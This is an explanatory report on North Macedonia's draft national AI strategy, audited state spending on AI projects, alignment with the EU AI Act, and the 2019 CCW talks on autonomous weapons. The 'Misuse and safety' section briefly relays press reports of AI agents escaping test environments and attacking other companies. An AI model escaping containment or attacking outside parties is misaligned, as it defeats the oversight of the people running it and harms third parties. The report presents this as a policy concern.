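# North Macedonia's AI policy and its chairing of the autonomous-weapons talks

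## How did North Macedonia arrive at a draft national AI strategy, and what does it propose?

North Macedonia is a country of about 1.8 million people in south-eastern Europe. It has been a candidate for European Union membership since 2005 and opened accession negotiations in 2022. It has no law specific to artificial intelligence. Its main planning document on the subject, the national AI strategy, was still a draft in autumn 2026, five years after work on it began. In 2019 and 2020, before work on the strategy began, the North Macedonian diplomat Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski chaired the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva.

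As an EU candidate, North Macedonia must adopt the body of EU law, known as the acquis, before it joins. The acquis now includes the AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. In *Aligning North Macedonia's AI Policy with the EU*, the Skopje think tank EPI notes that the Act also covers providers outside the Union whose systems affect people inside it, and concludes that the country will need to start aligning well before accession. A strategy cannot bring about that alignment, since it is not a law and binds no company. At most, it commits the government to a list of actions, including which laws to write.

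### Who makes AI policy

The Ministry of Digital Transformation is in charge of the strategy. Its minister, Stefan Andonovski, took office in June 2024 with the government of Prime Minister Hristijan Mickoski. The ministry inherited a project begun by others, including the Fund for Innovation and Technology Development (FITD), the state body that finances innovative companies.

Parliament and the state auditors play a smaller part. In February 2026 the Assembly hosted a public hearing on an audit of how the public sector might use AI, described in the State Audit Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Andonovski, the minister, argued at the discussion that AI will not replace people but that people who use it will replace those who don't, according to *Andonovski* (2026), a report by the state news agency MIA.

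CEE Legal Matters' *The Status and Future Prospects of AI Regulation and Development*, an article by lawyers at the firm Schoenherr, names the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) as supporters of North Macedonia's commitment to develop an AI strategy. The UNDP also advises the government on development and digital policy. The EU supports Vezilka, a national AI centre that the government launched in June 2026, according to BTA's *Skopje Launches National AI Center Project* (2026).

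Little is recorded about what UNDP did. "Support" could mean assessing the country's digital readiness, advising officials, providing money, or drafting text. There is no good evidence that UNDP wrote or paid for any part of the 2026 draft, and one general word is not enough to credit it with the document.

### From the working group of 2021 to the draft of 2026

FITD and the government began work on the strategy in 2021 and formed a working group to prepare it. Lawyers reported in 2024 that the group had produced no document fit to present. Neighbouring Serbia had adopted its first AI strategy at the end of 2019.

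CEE Legal Matters attributes the delay to insufficient data, a lack of human resources and weak technical capabilities. A government that wants to set targets for AI needs to know who already uses it and for what, which is hard without enough data. It also needs officials with the time and knowledge to write a strategy. Weak technical capabilities are a plausible obstacle too, but they seem a less convincing explanation, because planning for computing power that a country does not yet have is a large part of a strategy's purpose.

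Andonovski has given a different account of the country's position. In November 2026, a journalist asked him how far North Macedonia lagged behind European countries in AI. The minister replied that the one major deficiency was the absence of large data centres, Dimovski (2026) reported in *КОЈ ЌЕ ЈА КОРИСТИ ВЕШТАЧКАТА ИНТЕЛИГЕНЦИЈА ЌЕ НАПРЕДУВА, ОСТАНАТИТЕ ЌЕ СТАГНИРААТ* for the news site Vecer. Andonovski said the country does not lag at all in talent, skills or knowledge, and cited the results of its IT companies as proof.

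The minister's explanation seems to conflict with the lawyers' complaint about human resources, but both can be true, since a country may have good programmers in private firms and too few specialists in its ministries. The minister was also explaining why the country is behind in AI, not why a working group needed five years to produce a draft, which does not require a data centre. The change of government in 2024 probably delayed the draft as well, although that is an inference from the dates.

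In the meantime, SMART/MK2030, the national strategy for information and communication technology, covers AI in its fourth pillar. This put AI on the government's agenda as one part of a wider digital programme, but the separate AI strategy had still not been written.

On 17 September 2026, Andonovski announced that the working group would meet at the ministry the next day. The television station Sitel reported in *Македонија пред носење на првата Национална стратегија за Вештачка интелигенција* that the first draft would be presented there for the first time. According to Blazevski (2026) in *МАКЕДОНИЈА ДОБИВА ЗАКОН ЗА ВЕШТАЧКА ИНТЕЛИГЕНЦИЈА*, the plan was then to post the draft on ENER, the government's online register for public comment on laws and strategies, and to hold several public debates. Andonovski expected adoption by the end of the year.

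Publication was delayed almost immediately. On 14 October the draft had still not appeared, and the minister now expected to publish it the following week, according to *КАКО ЌЕ СЕ ШТИТИМЕ ОД ЗЛОУПОТРЕБАТА НА ВИ?* (Aurora, 2026). The target for adoption did not change. By 30 October the news site Faktor had described the draft's contents in *Македонија планира да привлече инвеститори во дата-центри, најавува закон за вештачка интелигенција*.

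### What the draft proposes

The outline below is based on news reports and the minister's statements, not the text of the draft, so it covers the government's priorities more than its measures.

Faktor reports that the state would create conditions that attract foreign technology companies and investment in data centres, and would at the same time establish a legal framework for the use of AI.

The investment strand continues existing government policy. In August 2026 Prime Minister Mickoski said that the country was negotiating with five or six potential investors in data centres, one of them a major multinational, as bne IntelliNews reported in *North Macedonia in talks with 5-6 investors over data centre projects* (2026). He argued that data centres will become increasingly important to the world economy and that the country should take the opportunity if it wants to grow faster.

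Minister Andonovski argued in November that the country had for too long deluded itself that it could develop by relying on other people's data centres, systems and agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). Macedonian is a small language, and he said nobody has built a large language model for it because the country has nowhere to build one. Investment in data centres, together with a planned national data centre, would bring the country's infrastructure closer to the EU's.

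Attracting foreign investors could bring economic benefits without reducing the dependence that worries Andonovski. A data centre that a foreign company builds near Skopje serves that company's customers, who may be anywhere. For Macedonian universities and ministries to gain computing capacity, the terms of the investment would have to reserve some for them, or the state would have to build its own. Whether the draft contains such terms is one of the more important things to check in the full text.

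The plan for an AI law is less settled than press headlines suggest. In September Andonovski said only that the ministry was considering a law as one of the strategy's activities. It would govern the ethical and principled use of AI, but not its production. Faktor likewise calls the document a strategy for the "use" of AI. This emphasis fits what the minister was saying abroad. On a panel about European sovereignty in AI at a Bucharest summit on 30 September, he said Europe must move from regulation to mass adoption, according to Nova Makedonija's *Андоновски од самитот „Импакт“* (2026).

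Andonovski told Sitel that the first draft was short, with "many concrete tasks for the institutions". If accurate, this is encouraging because short lists of tasks are easier to check than long statements of vision. But a task is concrete only when it has an owner, a deadline and funding. The minister's statements in September and October did not include a budget, the period the strategy would cover, or which institution would be responsible for each task.

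### Misuse and safety

At a business conference on 14 October, the minister, Andonovski, said that the strategy would include building resilience against malicious actors who abuse AI. He put knowledge first, followed by the skill to recognise an attack and by prevention, which he explained as being ready to respond. He also said that nobody fully succeeds at this and that attacks will inevitably happen.

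This is close to a public programme on cybersecurity and fraud, since it prepares people for attacks by someone with bad intentions. AI can also cause harm that nobody intends, for instance when an office relies on a faulty tool to decide who receives a benefit. Training citizens to spot attacks does not help the applicant in that case. Rules on "ethical and principled" use might, but they depend on a law that the ministry had not yet committed to drafting.

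Sitel's report on the draft strategy also covered calls for regulation by current and former researchers at leading AI companies in the United States, who feared that people could lose control of autonomous agents. It recounted cases in which agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies. Andonovski's remarks on the strategy did not address these risks. This is understandable, because North Macedonia mainly uses AI systems from abroad and has little influence over how foreign laboratories train them. But it does have a say in which agents its own institutions connect to public databases and with what permissions, and a strategy aimed at rapid adoption in the public administration would be a natural place to settle those questions.

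### Consultation and adoption

Andonovski had promised that interested parties could comment once the draft was published. No comments from companies, universities or civic organisations are publicly known, and it is unclear whether the promised debates took place. It is therefore impossible to judge how good the consultation was or whether anyone outside the working group has changed the text.

There is also no sign that the government had adopted the strategy by early December 2026. On 18 November the minister spoke to the press before a conference on AI agents organised by MASIT, the chamber of IT companies. Dimovski's report of those remarks covers support for small businesses, AI in public institutions and the need for data centres but does not mention the strategy, though one such omission is weak evidence. Still, adoption by the end of December would leave only about ten weeks from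 the planned publication date for comments, revision and a government decision, and the process had already slipped by a month between September and October.

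## What has the state spent on AI, and what has it built?

The state was paying for AI projects well before it had a draft strategy. Between 2018 and 2023, it spent €6,110,044 on them through FITD, its innovation fund. That figure comes from an audit that the State Audit Office completed in June 2025. An English summary appears in *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint publication by EUROSAI, the European organisation of public audit bodies. EPI, which took the figure from a secondary website, wrote in its September 2025 policy brief that over €6 million had gone into 48 projects since 2018 without producing one working system in the public sector.

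### What the auditors examined

The auditors examined whether the public sector was ready to use AI. Theirs was a performance audit, which assesses how well public bodies do their work rather than checking their accounts. Audit offices from twelve countries took part in the wider exercise, which Israel's office coordinated. They voted to cover nine topics, including strategy, budgets, infrastructure, security and staff, and turned them into more than 92 questions. Such questions can establish whether a country has an AI budget or enough specialists, but are less suited to judging whether a particular product works.

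The Macedonian auditors concluded that the public sector was not prepared. It had no AI strategy, legal framework, action plans or development budget, and its infrastructure and staffing were inadequate.

The €6.1 million figure is hard to interpret. The auditors counted projects "containing AI elements", which could cover both a company building its own model and one adding a small AI feature to an existing product, and their summary sets no threshold. The sources also give different dates for the spending. The State Audit Office's press release of August 2025 first gives a start date of 2012, which cannot be right because FITD was founded in December 2013. It later gives 2018 to 2023, as the summary does. The Auditor General mentioned 2019 to 2024 in parliament, but that is the period of the whole report.

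It is also unclear how much of the money was public. FITD co-finances projects, so the companies pay part of the cost. The summary gives €6.1 million as the projects' "total value", while the press release opens with it as the amount of co-financing. If the summary is correct, the state paid less than €6.1 million. Either way, the average is about €127,000 per project, which is modest for developing and testing a new product.

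### Did the projects fail?

None of the 48 projects went into use in the public sector, and only one was in public administration. FITD's job was to help companies innovate, so a firm that won a grant for a marketing tool had no particular reason to get it used in the public sector. The areas with the most projects were IT, agriculture, medicine, e-commerce and marketing.

The auditors blamed poor promotion and the lack of a public register of AI projects. A register would help a hospital or ministry find a suitable product, but the institution would still need money to buy it, staff to run it and a legal basis for using it. The same audit found all three inadequate, and these gaps seem a more convincing explanation than poor publicity.

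A fairer test would be whether the products worked and found customers. FITD could not answer that, according to the State Audit Office's *The Fund for Innovation and Technology Development has not established a centralized* (2025). The fund had no central database of its support and did not systematically follow projects after they ended, so it could not learn which ones were worth funding. Auditors checked ten completed projects from across its portfolio and found that three earned revenue. The other seven had received about €1.3 million of the €1.7 million that FITD put into the sample. Ten projects are too few to support a general failure rate, nothing indicates that they were AI projects, and any innovation fund should expect many of its projects to fail.

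The audit's figures imply that FITD gave about €86 million in total support. The 48 AI projects would account for roughly 7 per cent of that, although the two sums may cover different years. In June 2024 the government recommended suspending FITD's open calls, and the fund's board did so. A July 2025 law then merged FITD into a new agency for innovation and entrepreneurship. The auditors had recommended a central database of AI projects. FITD kept no such database, so a new one would have to draw on the defunct fund's records.

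### AI in public institutions

The audit does not rule out some use of AI by public institutions. In 2023 the government launched ADA, a digital assistant that gave information about investment opportunities. It cost €150,000 and is no longer running, partly because the state did not renew its contract with the company that built and maintained it. An AI service needs maintenance for as long as people rely on it, so budgets that cover only the launch will lead to more services shutting down as ADA did.

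A more ambitious system, now in a pilot for the emergency number 112, transcribes and translates calls as they happen and recommends actions to the operator. The auditors found that a shortage of money and the lack of a legal and technical framework were holding back full use. Some caution is justified, since a mistranscribed address could send an ambulance to the wrong place, and calls contain sensitive information about health and crime. The auditors said that such a project needs a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks to people's privacy. They found that institutions did not regularly carry out these assessments. The Personal Data Protection Agency (2025) also called for formal assessments, technical safeguards and clear accountability, but the auditors found that the agency lacks the capacity to supervise AI projects properly.

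Universities have made some progress in language technology. In 2024 Ss. Cyril and Methodius University in Skopje developed Buki, a model that turns spoken Macedonian into punctuated text. The auditors considered it suitable for schools, public administration and people with disabilities, but that does not show that any office has adopted it. Two of the university's faculties reported more than 1,700 bachelor's theses, 220 master's theses and 37 doctoral dissertations related to AI. These numbers support the minister's claim that the country has talent, but they do not show how many of the graduates stayed in the country or went to work for the state.

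MIA reported from the parliamentary discussion of the audit that the Ministry of Digital Transformation was using AI models by February 2026. Andonovski, the minister, said they had made work faster without job losses, but MIA's report includes no measurements. An MP at the same event said the Assembly also uses some AI tools, and the auditors have been developing their own.

### The condition of digital government

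A lack of digital skills is a bigger obstacle than a lack of internet access. The audit found that 5G covers 96.99 per cent of the population and that very fast fixed connections are available to 68 per cent of households, but UNDP puts the share of people with basic digital skills at 32 per cent. Many people without those skills would get little use from an online-only AI service unless someone helped them.

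Public data, which companies and researchers use to build and test AI systems, is in worse shape than the networks. The state opened an open-data portal in 2018, but it stopped working at the beginning of 2025 and was still down when the auditors checked that summer. The country was also missing from the European reports on open data for 2023 and 2024, partly because it had no designated contact person. The ministry nominated one in April 2025.

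According to the State Audit Office's annual report for 2025, 43 per cent of the ministry's posts were vacant. Four of its ten departments lacked managers, and six smaller units had no staff. In 2024, 83 per cent of the ministry's spending was transfers to public broadcasting, which left about €5.4 million for everything else, including salaries and all its digital projects.

Weak staffing has also harmed security elsewhere in the state. EPI lists ransomware and phishing attacks on public institutions, including the ministries of agriculture and education in 2022 and the Health Insurance Fund in 2023. Republika reported that state auditors linked the attack on the health fund to the lack of a coherent IT strategy, too few staff and outdated servers. These weaknesses are unrelated to AI, but an AI system connected to the same servers would be exposed to them.

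International rankings show roughly where the country falls behind. The 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, which EUROSAI reproduces, scores countries out of 100 in three areas and averages the scores.

| Country | Government | Technology sector | Data and infrastructure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | 69.88 | 38.22 | 67.35 | 58.49 |
| Montenegro | 39.41 | 33.40 | 69.48 | 47.43 |
| Albania | 47.93 | 28.36 | 60.11 | 45.47 |
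| North Macedonia | 36.51 | 32.36 | 66.50 | 45.12 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 26.74 | 29.25 | 55.06 | 37.02 |

North Macedonia almost matches Serbia on data and infrastructure. More than four fifths of the gap in their total scores comes from the government category, plausibly in part because Serbia has had an AI strategy since 2019. This is hard to reconcile with Andonovski's statement in November 2026 that the absence of large data centres was the country's one major deficiency. However, "data and infrastructure" is a broad category, and a good score does not mean that a country has the computers to train AI models. The auditors agreed with the minister that supercomputers and reliable data centres were lacking, but did not think that this was the only problem.

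### The recommendations and the minister's reply

The auditors made six recommendations to the ministry, which is to carry them out with the government and others. They asked for a strategic and legal framework, better infrastructure, a central database of AI projects and effective protection of personal data. They also wanted closer cooperation between the administration, universities and business, and work on the country's international standing in digital matters. The last seems the least useful, because rankings should improve on their own if the government does the rest.

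According to the State Audit Office, Andonovski said at the February 2026 discussion that the ministry was already running projects to prepare for AI in the public sector. He also pointed out that national strategic documents now include AI, and he mentioned the new national AI centre. In the accounts by the Audit Office and MIA, he neither disputes the €6.1 million nor explains what became of the 48 projects. His answer was about the future, which is understandable for a minister who took office in 2024, after the grants were made. But unless someone follows what happens to the new projects, they are open to the same weakness as the old ones.

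### Vezilka and the Macedonian language model

Andonovski told parliament that the state funds Vezilka, the national AI centre, with backing from the EU and the academic community. Its budget is over €5.5 million, nearly as much as the value of all 48 earlier projects. The state is thus moving from many small grants to one large project, which is easier to supervise but would cost more if it failed.

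Vezilka's first aim is a large language model for Macedonian, a system that can write, summarise and answer questions in the language. Andonovski expects such a model to process Macedonian texts and their context more precisely. Developers first have to collect a large amount of good Macedonian text and remove duplicates and errors. They then either train a new model on it or continue training an existing one, which takes less computing power. Both need far more computing power than an ordinary university has. Vezilka is to get it through Pharos, an AI centre in Greece that gives it access to European supercomputers.

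This arrangement weakens the minister's argument that nobody has built a Macedonian model because the country has nowhere to build one, since the team can work remotely from Skopje while the training runs elsewhere. The shortage of text may be harder to solve. Much less is written in Macedonian than in English, and a supercomputer can't fully make up for that.

Once a model has been trained, it needs testing on the tasks officials would give it, and then permanent computing capacity to answer requests every day. The plan is to train officials before they use the model, which is sensible because fluent Macedonian could make a wrong answer about a citizen's rights look more trustworthy than it is. But training officials will not be enough if they have no time to check the answers, which is a real possibility in understaffed offices.

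The centre's project is under way, but in November 2026 the language model was still only a plan.

### The national data centre and the private ones

The government also plans a national data centre near Skopje, which could start in 2027. It could provide the permanent capacity that a Macedonian model would need, and it would address part of the auditors' criticism of the infrastructure. Whether it also makes public systems safer depends on who runs it. The Health Insurance Fund lacked staff and a strategy as well as modern servers, and the centre would supply only the servers.

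This public project is separate from the private data centres that the government hopes to attract and for which the country changed its laws in 2026. Critics object to how much electricity the private centres would use, their effect on the environment and the rushed changes to the law.

The government's case rests on Prime Minister Mickoski's argument that data centres would speed up economic growth. That could be true without answering the critics' objections. Data centres draw power day and night, so their effect on other consumers depends on whether investors add generating capacity and pay for their grid connections. The environmental impact depends largely on the source of that power and how the buildings are cooled. A data centre also employs few people once it is built, so the terms on tax and electricity matter more to the public benefit than the announced value of the investment.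 A longer legislative procedure would have given parliament and the public time to examine those terms, so the complaint about haste deserves serious attention even from people who want the data centres.

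## What would EU membership require of North Macedonia's AI rules?

The AI Act is an EU regulation, which means that it applies directly in every member state without a national law to repeat it. It would bind North Macedonia's companies and public bodies from the day the country joined, unless the accession treaty gave them more time. Before that day, only a national law can give the Act's rules general force in the country. The rules may also change before then, since the acquis keeps evolving, as the European Policy Institute's *Annual insight on EU rule of law 2025* notes. (EPI is the institute's short name.)

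### Where the negotiations stand

The EU divides the acquis into chapters, which are grouped into six clusters. Digital policy, including AI, belongs to Chapter 10. Extracts from the European Commission's 2026 country report, published by Vecer, show that the Commission has finished comparing Macedonian law with the acquis in all six clusters. The government is still preparing the documents it needs to open the first cluster, on fundamentals such as democracy and the courts. That cluster has to open before the others, so talks on the digital chapter have not begun.

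The main obstacle to membership is a constitutional change unrelated to technology. Bulgaria wants the constitution to mention Bulgarians among the country's peoples, and the Council of the EU called for amendments to that effect in July 2022. The Commission found no progress on them. Prime Minister Mickoski said in November 2026 that his government's position had not changed and that enlargement should depend on results rather than bilateral disputes, according to SkopjeDiem's *PM Mickoski and EU Ambassador Rokas Address 2026 EC Progress Report* (2026).

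EPI warns that failing to align with the AI Act could delay accession. Such a failure seems unlikely to make much difference while the constitutional dispute lasts, because even a perfect AI law would not open the first negotiating cluster. The government also has no accession date to plan towards.

### Why the Act already matters to Macedonian firms

Some companies must comply with the Act before North Macedonia joins the EU. Under Article 2, the Act covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. A Skopje company that sells CV-sorting software to an employer in Slovenia would therefore have to meet the Act's requirements for that product and appoint a representative in the EU.

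The EU's AI rules affect North Macedonia's IT companies, which Radonjanin, Lazarevska and Srbinoski (2024), in *North Macedonia*, describe as key exporters that often work under contract for global firms. A Skopje company could sell hiring software to a Macedonian employer without meeting any of the EU's requirements, as long as nobody used the results in the EU. Job applicants in Ljubljana would then be better protected than applicants in Skopje when employers used the same Macedonian product.

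### What the AI Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for and how much harm that use could do.

| Risk level | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring that leads to unfair treatment | Ban |
| High | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | Strict duties for the provider and the user |
| Limited | A customer-service chatbot | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
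| Minimal | A spam filter | No specific duties, only voluntary codes |

One technology can fall under several risk levels. EPI gives emotion recognition as an example of limited risk, but the European Commission's online guide to the regulation, *AI Act*, lists it as high-risk and includes its use in workplaces and schools among nine banned practices.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material used to train them. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

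The timetable in EPI's September 2025 brief, with the Act applying generally from August 2026 and in full from August 2027, is out of date. In June 2026 the Council approved amendments to the Act known as the AI Omnibus, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The high-risk rules now start in December 2027, according to *Щось пішло не так* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian business site Ekonomichna Pravda.

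Other parts already apply. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes began on 2 August 2026, the same day the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). A ninth ban, which the Omnibus added, takes effect in December 2026 and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

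### What a member state must create

National authorities enforce much of the Act, so membership would require institutions as well as rules. Article 70 requires each state to have at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems and can order a company to fix or withdraw them. Each state also needs a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that check whether a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale.

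EPI concludes that North Macedonia must accredit or establish such bodies, but this may be less urgent than it sounds. Under Article 43, providers of most high-risk systems outside biometrics assess conformity themselves, and a firm that needs an outside assessor can hire one in another country. A small state could reasonably assign its first specialists to the surveillance authority instead, because self-assessment is of little use if nobody checks it.

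Penalties are the third requirement. Article 99 allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches. Each state decides how far it can fine its own public bodies, which would matter in North Macedonia because ministries are among the likely users of high-risk systems.

Several article numbers in EPI's brief come from the Commission's 2021 proposal. In the final regulation, the duty to disclose chatbots is in Article 50 (not 52), the assessment of effects on fundamental rights is in Article 27 (not 29), and penalties are in Article 99 (not 71).

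### The law that applies today

The Law on Personal Data Protection took effect in February 2020 and closely follows the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. It covers automated processing of personal data, including profiling, which means using the data to evaluate people or predict things about them. Article 9 requires processing to be lawful, fair, transparent and accurate. Articles 17 and 18 entitle people to meaningful information about the logic and consequences of automated decisions.

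This law applies directly whenever an AI system processes personal data. EPI writes that it applies to AI only by analogy, but EPI's own discussion of profiling implies that it applies directly. An analogy is needed to use the accuracy principle against algorithmic bias, because software can treat a whole group unfairly even when every fact about an applicant is correct.

The law has no risk classes or conformity checks, and it does not cover AI that works without personal data, such as software that controls a power grid. Enforcement is also weak. Article 66 lets the Personal Data Protection Agency demand information and inspect data, but EPI reports that the agency is short of staff, money and technical equipment. The state auditors also doubted that it could supervise AI.

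Copyright is another gap. Radonjanin and colleagues find that Macedonian law has no exception that would let AI developers mine protected works, so training a model on them without a licence may infringe copyright. EU law has exceptions for text and data mining, although rights holders can opt out of commercial uses. The lack of an exception could limit the text available for Vezilka's planned language model.

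### One benefit application under both regimes

Suppose a ministry buys software that ranks applicants for a housing allowance by estimated need. The developer trained it on past decisions, in which officials often turned down people from villages. A mother of two from a village applies, and the software ranks her too low to receive the allowance.

Under current law, the ministry must tell her about the automated processing and give her meaningful information about how it works. She can complain to the agency, which can demand the ministry's records. The Law on Personal Data Protection, like the GDPR, also restricts fully automated decisions, but the ministry could argue that an official signed off on the list, even if the official never changed it. Her biggest difficulty is getting evidence, because her own data are correct and she cannot see how the software ranked other villagers. Nobody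 had to test the software for this kind of bias before the ministry started using it.

Under the AI Act, the developer and the ministry would have to do most of the work before anyone applied for a benefit. Annex III classes software as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. From December 2027 the developer would have to examine the training data for bias, document the system, design it so that people can oversee it, and assess its conformity before selling it. The ministry would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, assign trained staff to oversee the software, and tell applicants about it. Article 86 would entitle an applicant to a clear explanation of the software's role in the decision.

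None of this guarantees her the allowance. A developer can test for bias badly, and an official can approve the system's output without checking it. But a court or authority would have documents to examine, and someone would have had to look for bias before it affected her.

Her appeal would still depend on national administrative law, which the AI Act would not amend. Radonjanin and colleagues argue that the General Administrative Procedure Act would need amending before AI could deliver public services, because it governs the validity of official documents and the deadlines for exercising rights.

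### How far would the planned law go?

Blazevski reported that the law Minister Andonovski is considering would cover the ethical use of AI but not its production. No draft is public, so any comparison with the AI Act has to rely on this description.

A law on use could ban social scoring, make institutions disclose their use of chatbots, and require the ministry in the housing example to assess the risks and keep an official in charge. If the minister means that the law should leave research alone, that also fits the AI Act, which exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

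The mismatch concerns companies that develop AI systems and supply them to others. The Act places most duties for high-risk systems on these companies because they choose the training data and know how the systems work. Under a law that binds only users, the ministry would have to oversee software whose developer was not required to give it any documentation. It could demand documents in the purchase contract, but only if officials knew what to ask for.

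Andonovski's approach is defensible because North Macedonia imports much of its AI, and foreign providers that also sell in the EU will have to meet the Act's standards anyway. But those standards don't cover systems that Macedonian firms build for Macedonian institutions, including the kind of public-sector product that the state wants more of. A law that left out production would also exclude Vezilka's language model, although it could count as a general-purpose model under the Act if the centre offered it in the EU.

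### A full law now, or something lighter?

EPI wants a separate law that mirrors the Act's risk levels, rather than amendments to the data protection law. The law would ban systems that pose an unacceptable risk, require an assessment of fundamental rights before anyone uses a high-risk system, and oblige companies to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. People harmed by a system could seek redress. The government would also amend the laws on health, finance, employment and education, and either expand the data protection agency or create a new AI authority.

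The substantive argument for a separate law is strong, since data protection law was never meant to deal with product testing. EPI also warns that a late start would force the country into a large legislative overhaul just before accession, but this argument is weaker. The AI Act will apply directly on accession, so the country will then have to repeal most of a national copy, keeping mainly the parts on authorities, procedures and penalties. The lasting gain would be trained people and working institutions.

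Radonjanin and colleagues advise against simply copying the Act and favour rules that suit the country's circumstances. They suggest starting with non-binding ethical guidelines, which Serbia already has. Guidelines are quick to write and would teach officials the vocabulary, but they would not give the woman in the housing example any rights she could enforce.

Waiting has become easier to defend since the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules. A country that had copied the Act in 2025 would already need to amend its copy. A complex law that an understaffed agency cannot enforce could also burden honest firms while careless ones ignore it. But the postponement gives no reason to delay the bans or the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

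Introducing the law in stages therefore looks more sensible than copying the EU's rules in full or relying on guidelines alone. Parliament could start with the bans, the transparency duties and binding rules for AI that public bodies use to decide on people's rights, including duties for its suppliers. The rest could follow as the authority gains staff. EPI complains that the country lacks a framework for consulting business and civil society. That would be a problem for this option too, because those groups know best which systems are already in use.

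### The Commission's assessment and the Council of Europe treaty

The European Commission's *North Macedonia Report 2026* came out on 4 November 2026. Andonovski announced that it found "good progress" in Chapter 10 and raised the country's level of preparedness, after "some" progress in 2025 and "limited" progress from 2021 to 2024. In his statement, which Vecer published, he attributed the progress to more electronic services, a doubling in their use, better data exchange between institutions, stronger cybersecurity, and new laws and strategies in line with European standards.

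He did not mention AI. The grade covers the whole chapter, including telecommunications and media, so it does not measure the quality of AI rules. A country can earn it by putting services online, even if it has no AI law. Data protection belongs to a different chapter. The data protection agency is short of staff and money, according to EPI, which cites the Commission's 2024 report among other sources. If the government chooses the agency to supervise AI, these shortages will be at least as relevant as the better digital grade.

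North Macedonia also belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. In September 2024 the Council opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty covers public authorities' use of AI but binds only states that ratify it. If North Macedonia did so, it could face duties on systems such as the benefit software well before EU accession. Whether it has signed is unconfirmed, but the Council's public treaty list records signatures and ratifications.

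## What happened in the autonomous-weapons talks under Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, though states had not agreed on a definition when Gjorgjinski chaired the talks. Governments have held these talks since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the discussions since 2017. Every state that belongs to the treaty may take part, and other states, international bodies and campaign groups can attend. In 2019 the GGE's task was to explore the options and agree on recommendations, but it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

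### What a chair can do

The GGE decides by consensus, so any state can block a text that all the others support. Its report then goes to a meeting of the treaty's parties, who also decide by consensus, which gives an opponent a second chance to stop a proposal.

A chair in this system can propose the agenda, write the drafts and call informal meetings between the official ones, but cannot overrule anyone. Drafting matters most, because delegates who are short of time tend to amend the text they are given. The chair can also publish a summary in his own name, so states cannot veto it and are not bound by it.

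Gjorgjinski was North Macedonia's minister counsellor and chargé d'affaires ad interim, according to UN Geneva's *CCW / LAWS Press conference*. A chargé d'affaires ad interim is a diplomat who runs a mission while it has no ambassador.

### The 2019 sessions

The treaty's parties gave the GGE seven official days in 2019, three fewer than in earlier years. Gjorgjinski made up the difference with three days of informal sessions, according to *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The informal sessions had no interpreters, and France complained that this put some delegations at a disadvantage.

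Gjorgjinski described his methods in the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). Delegations had asked for a discussion aimed at results, so he left out the usual general debate. He added an agenda item on the challenges that autonomous weapons might pose to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Before informal meetings in May and June, he circulated draft conclusions as "non-papers", which have no official standing. In the June version, he suggested some points as possible new guiding principles.

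He also wrote questions for delegates to answer, and they spent part of the first morning of the March session debating whether to delete them. Someone suggested a footnote saying the questions were only the chair's and needed no consensus, but one delegation rejected even that, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019).

The main dispute was over what the talks should lead to. Many states wanted a binding treaty or a new CCW protocol, and after Jordan's announcement in August, 29 supported an outright ban. France and Germany proposed a political declaration with no legal force. Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States argued that the laws of war already covered these weapons and saw no need for further legal measures. Smaller proposals included Portugal's for a document compiling the existing law.

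The countries disagreed partly because they expected different things from the technology. Russia and the United States argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise and help armies follow the law. Brazil feared that it would weaken the idea that people are responsible for their choices. Both views could be right about different weapons, which is one reason general statements were easier to agree on than limits.

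### The last night in August

The final session ran until 03:08 on 22 August. Acheson (2019) gives a hostile account of the session in *While a few countries control the CCW*, written for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that favours a ban.

The hardest bargaining was over the words "human control". Most states used the term, and earlier GGE reports had included it. The United States preferred "human judgement", arguing that people understood "control" in conflicting ways, and Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin say "human control" was removed as a stand-alone phrase because the United States insisted. Acheson says France, Russia and the United Kingdom also objected. The report instead used "human-machine interaction", which everyone could accept because it does not imply that the human is in charge.

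Russia also insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons. This frustrated other delegations, and Acheson calls it surreal. Russia's position had some logic, since many existing weapons have autonomous functions and a definition based on autonomy alone might cover them. But a definition that leaves autonomy out would probably not identify the weapons that worried everyone else.

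Acheson also criticizes the chair. When Russia demanded changes to every paragraph of the draft conclusions and recommendations, the text went up on a screen with the edits tracked. When Ireland and South Africa asked why a passage on algorithmic bias had disappeared, although nobody had objected to it, they got no real answer. A chair who needs Russia's consent has a reason to spend time on Russia's edits. The treatment of Ireland and South Africa is harder to defend, because an uncontested passage should have been easy to restore.

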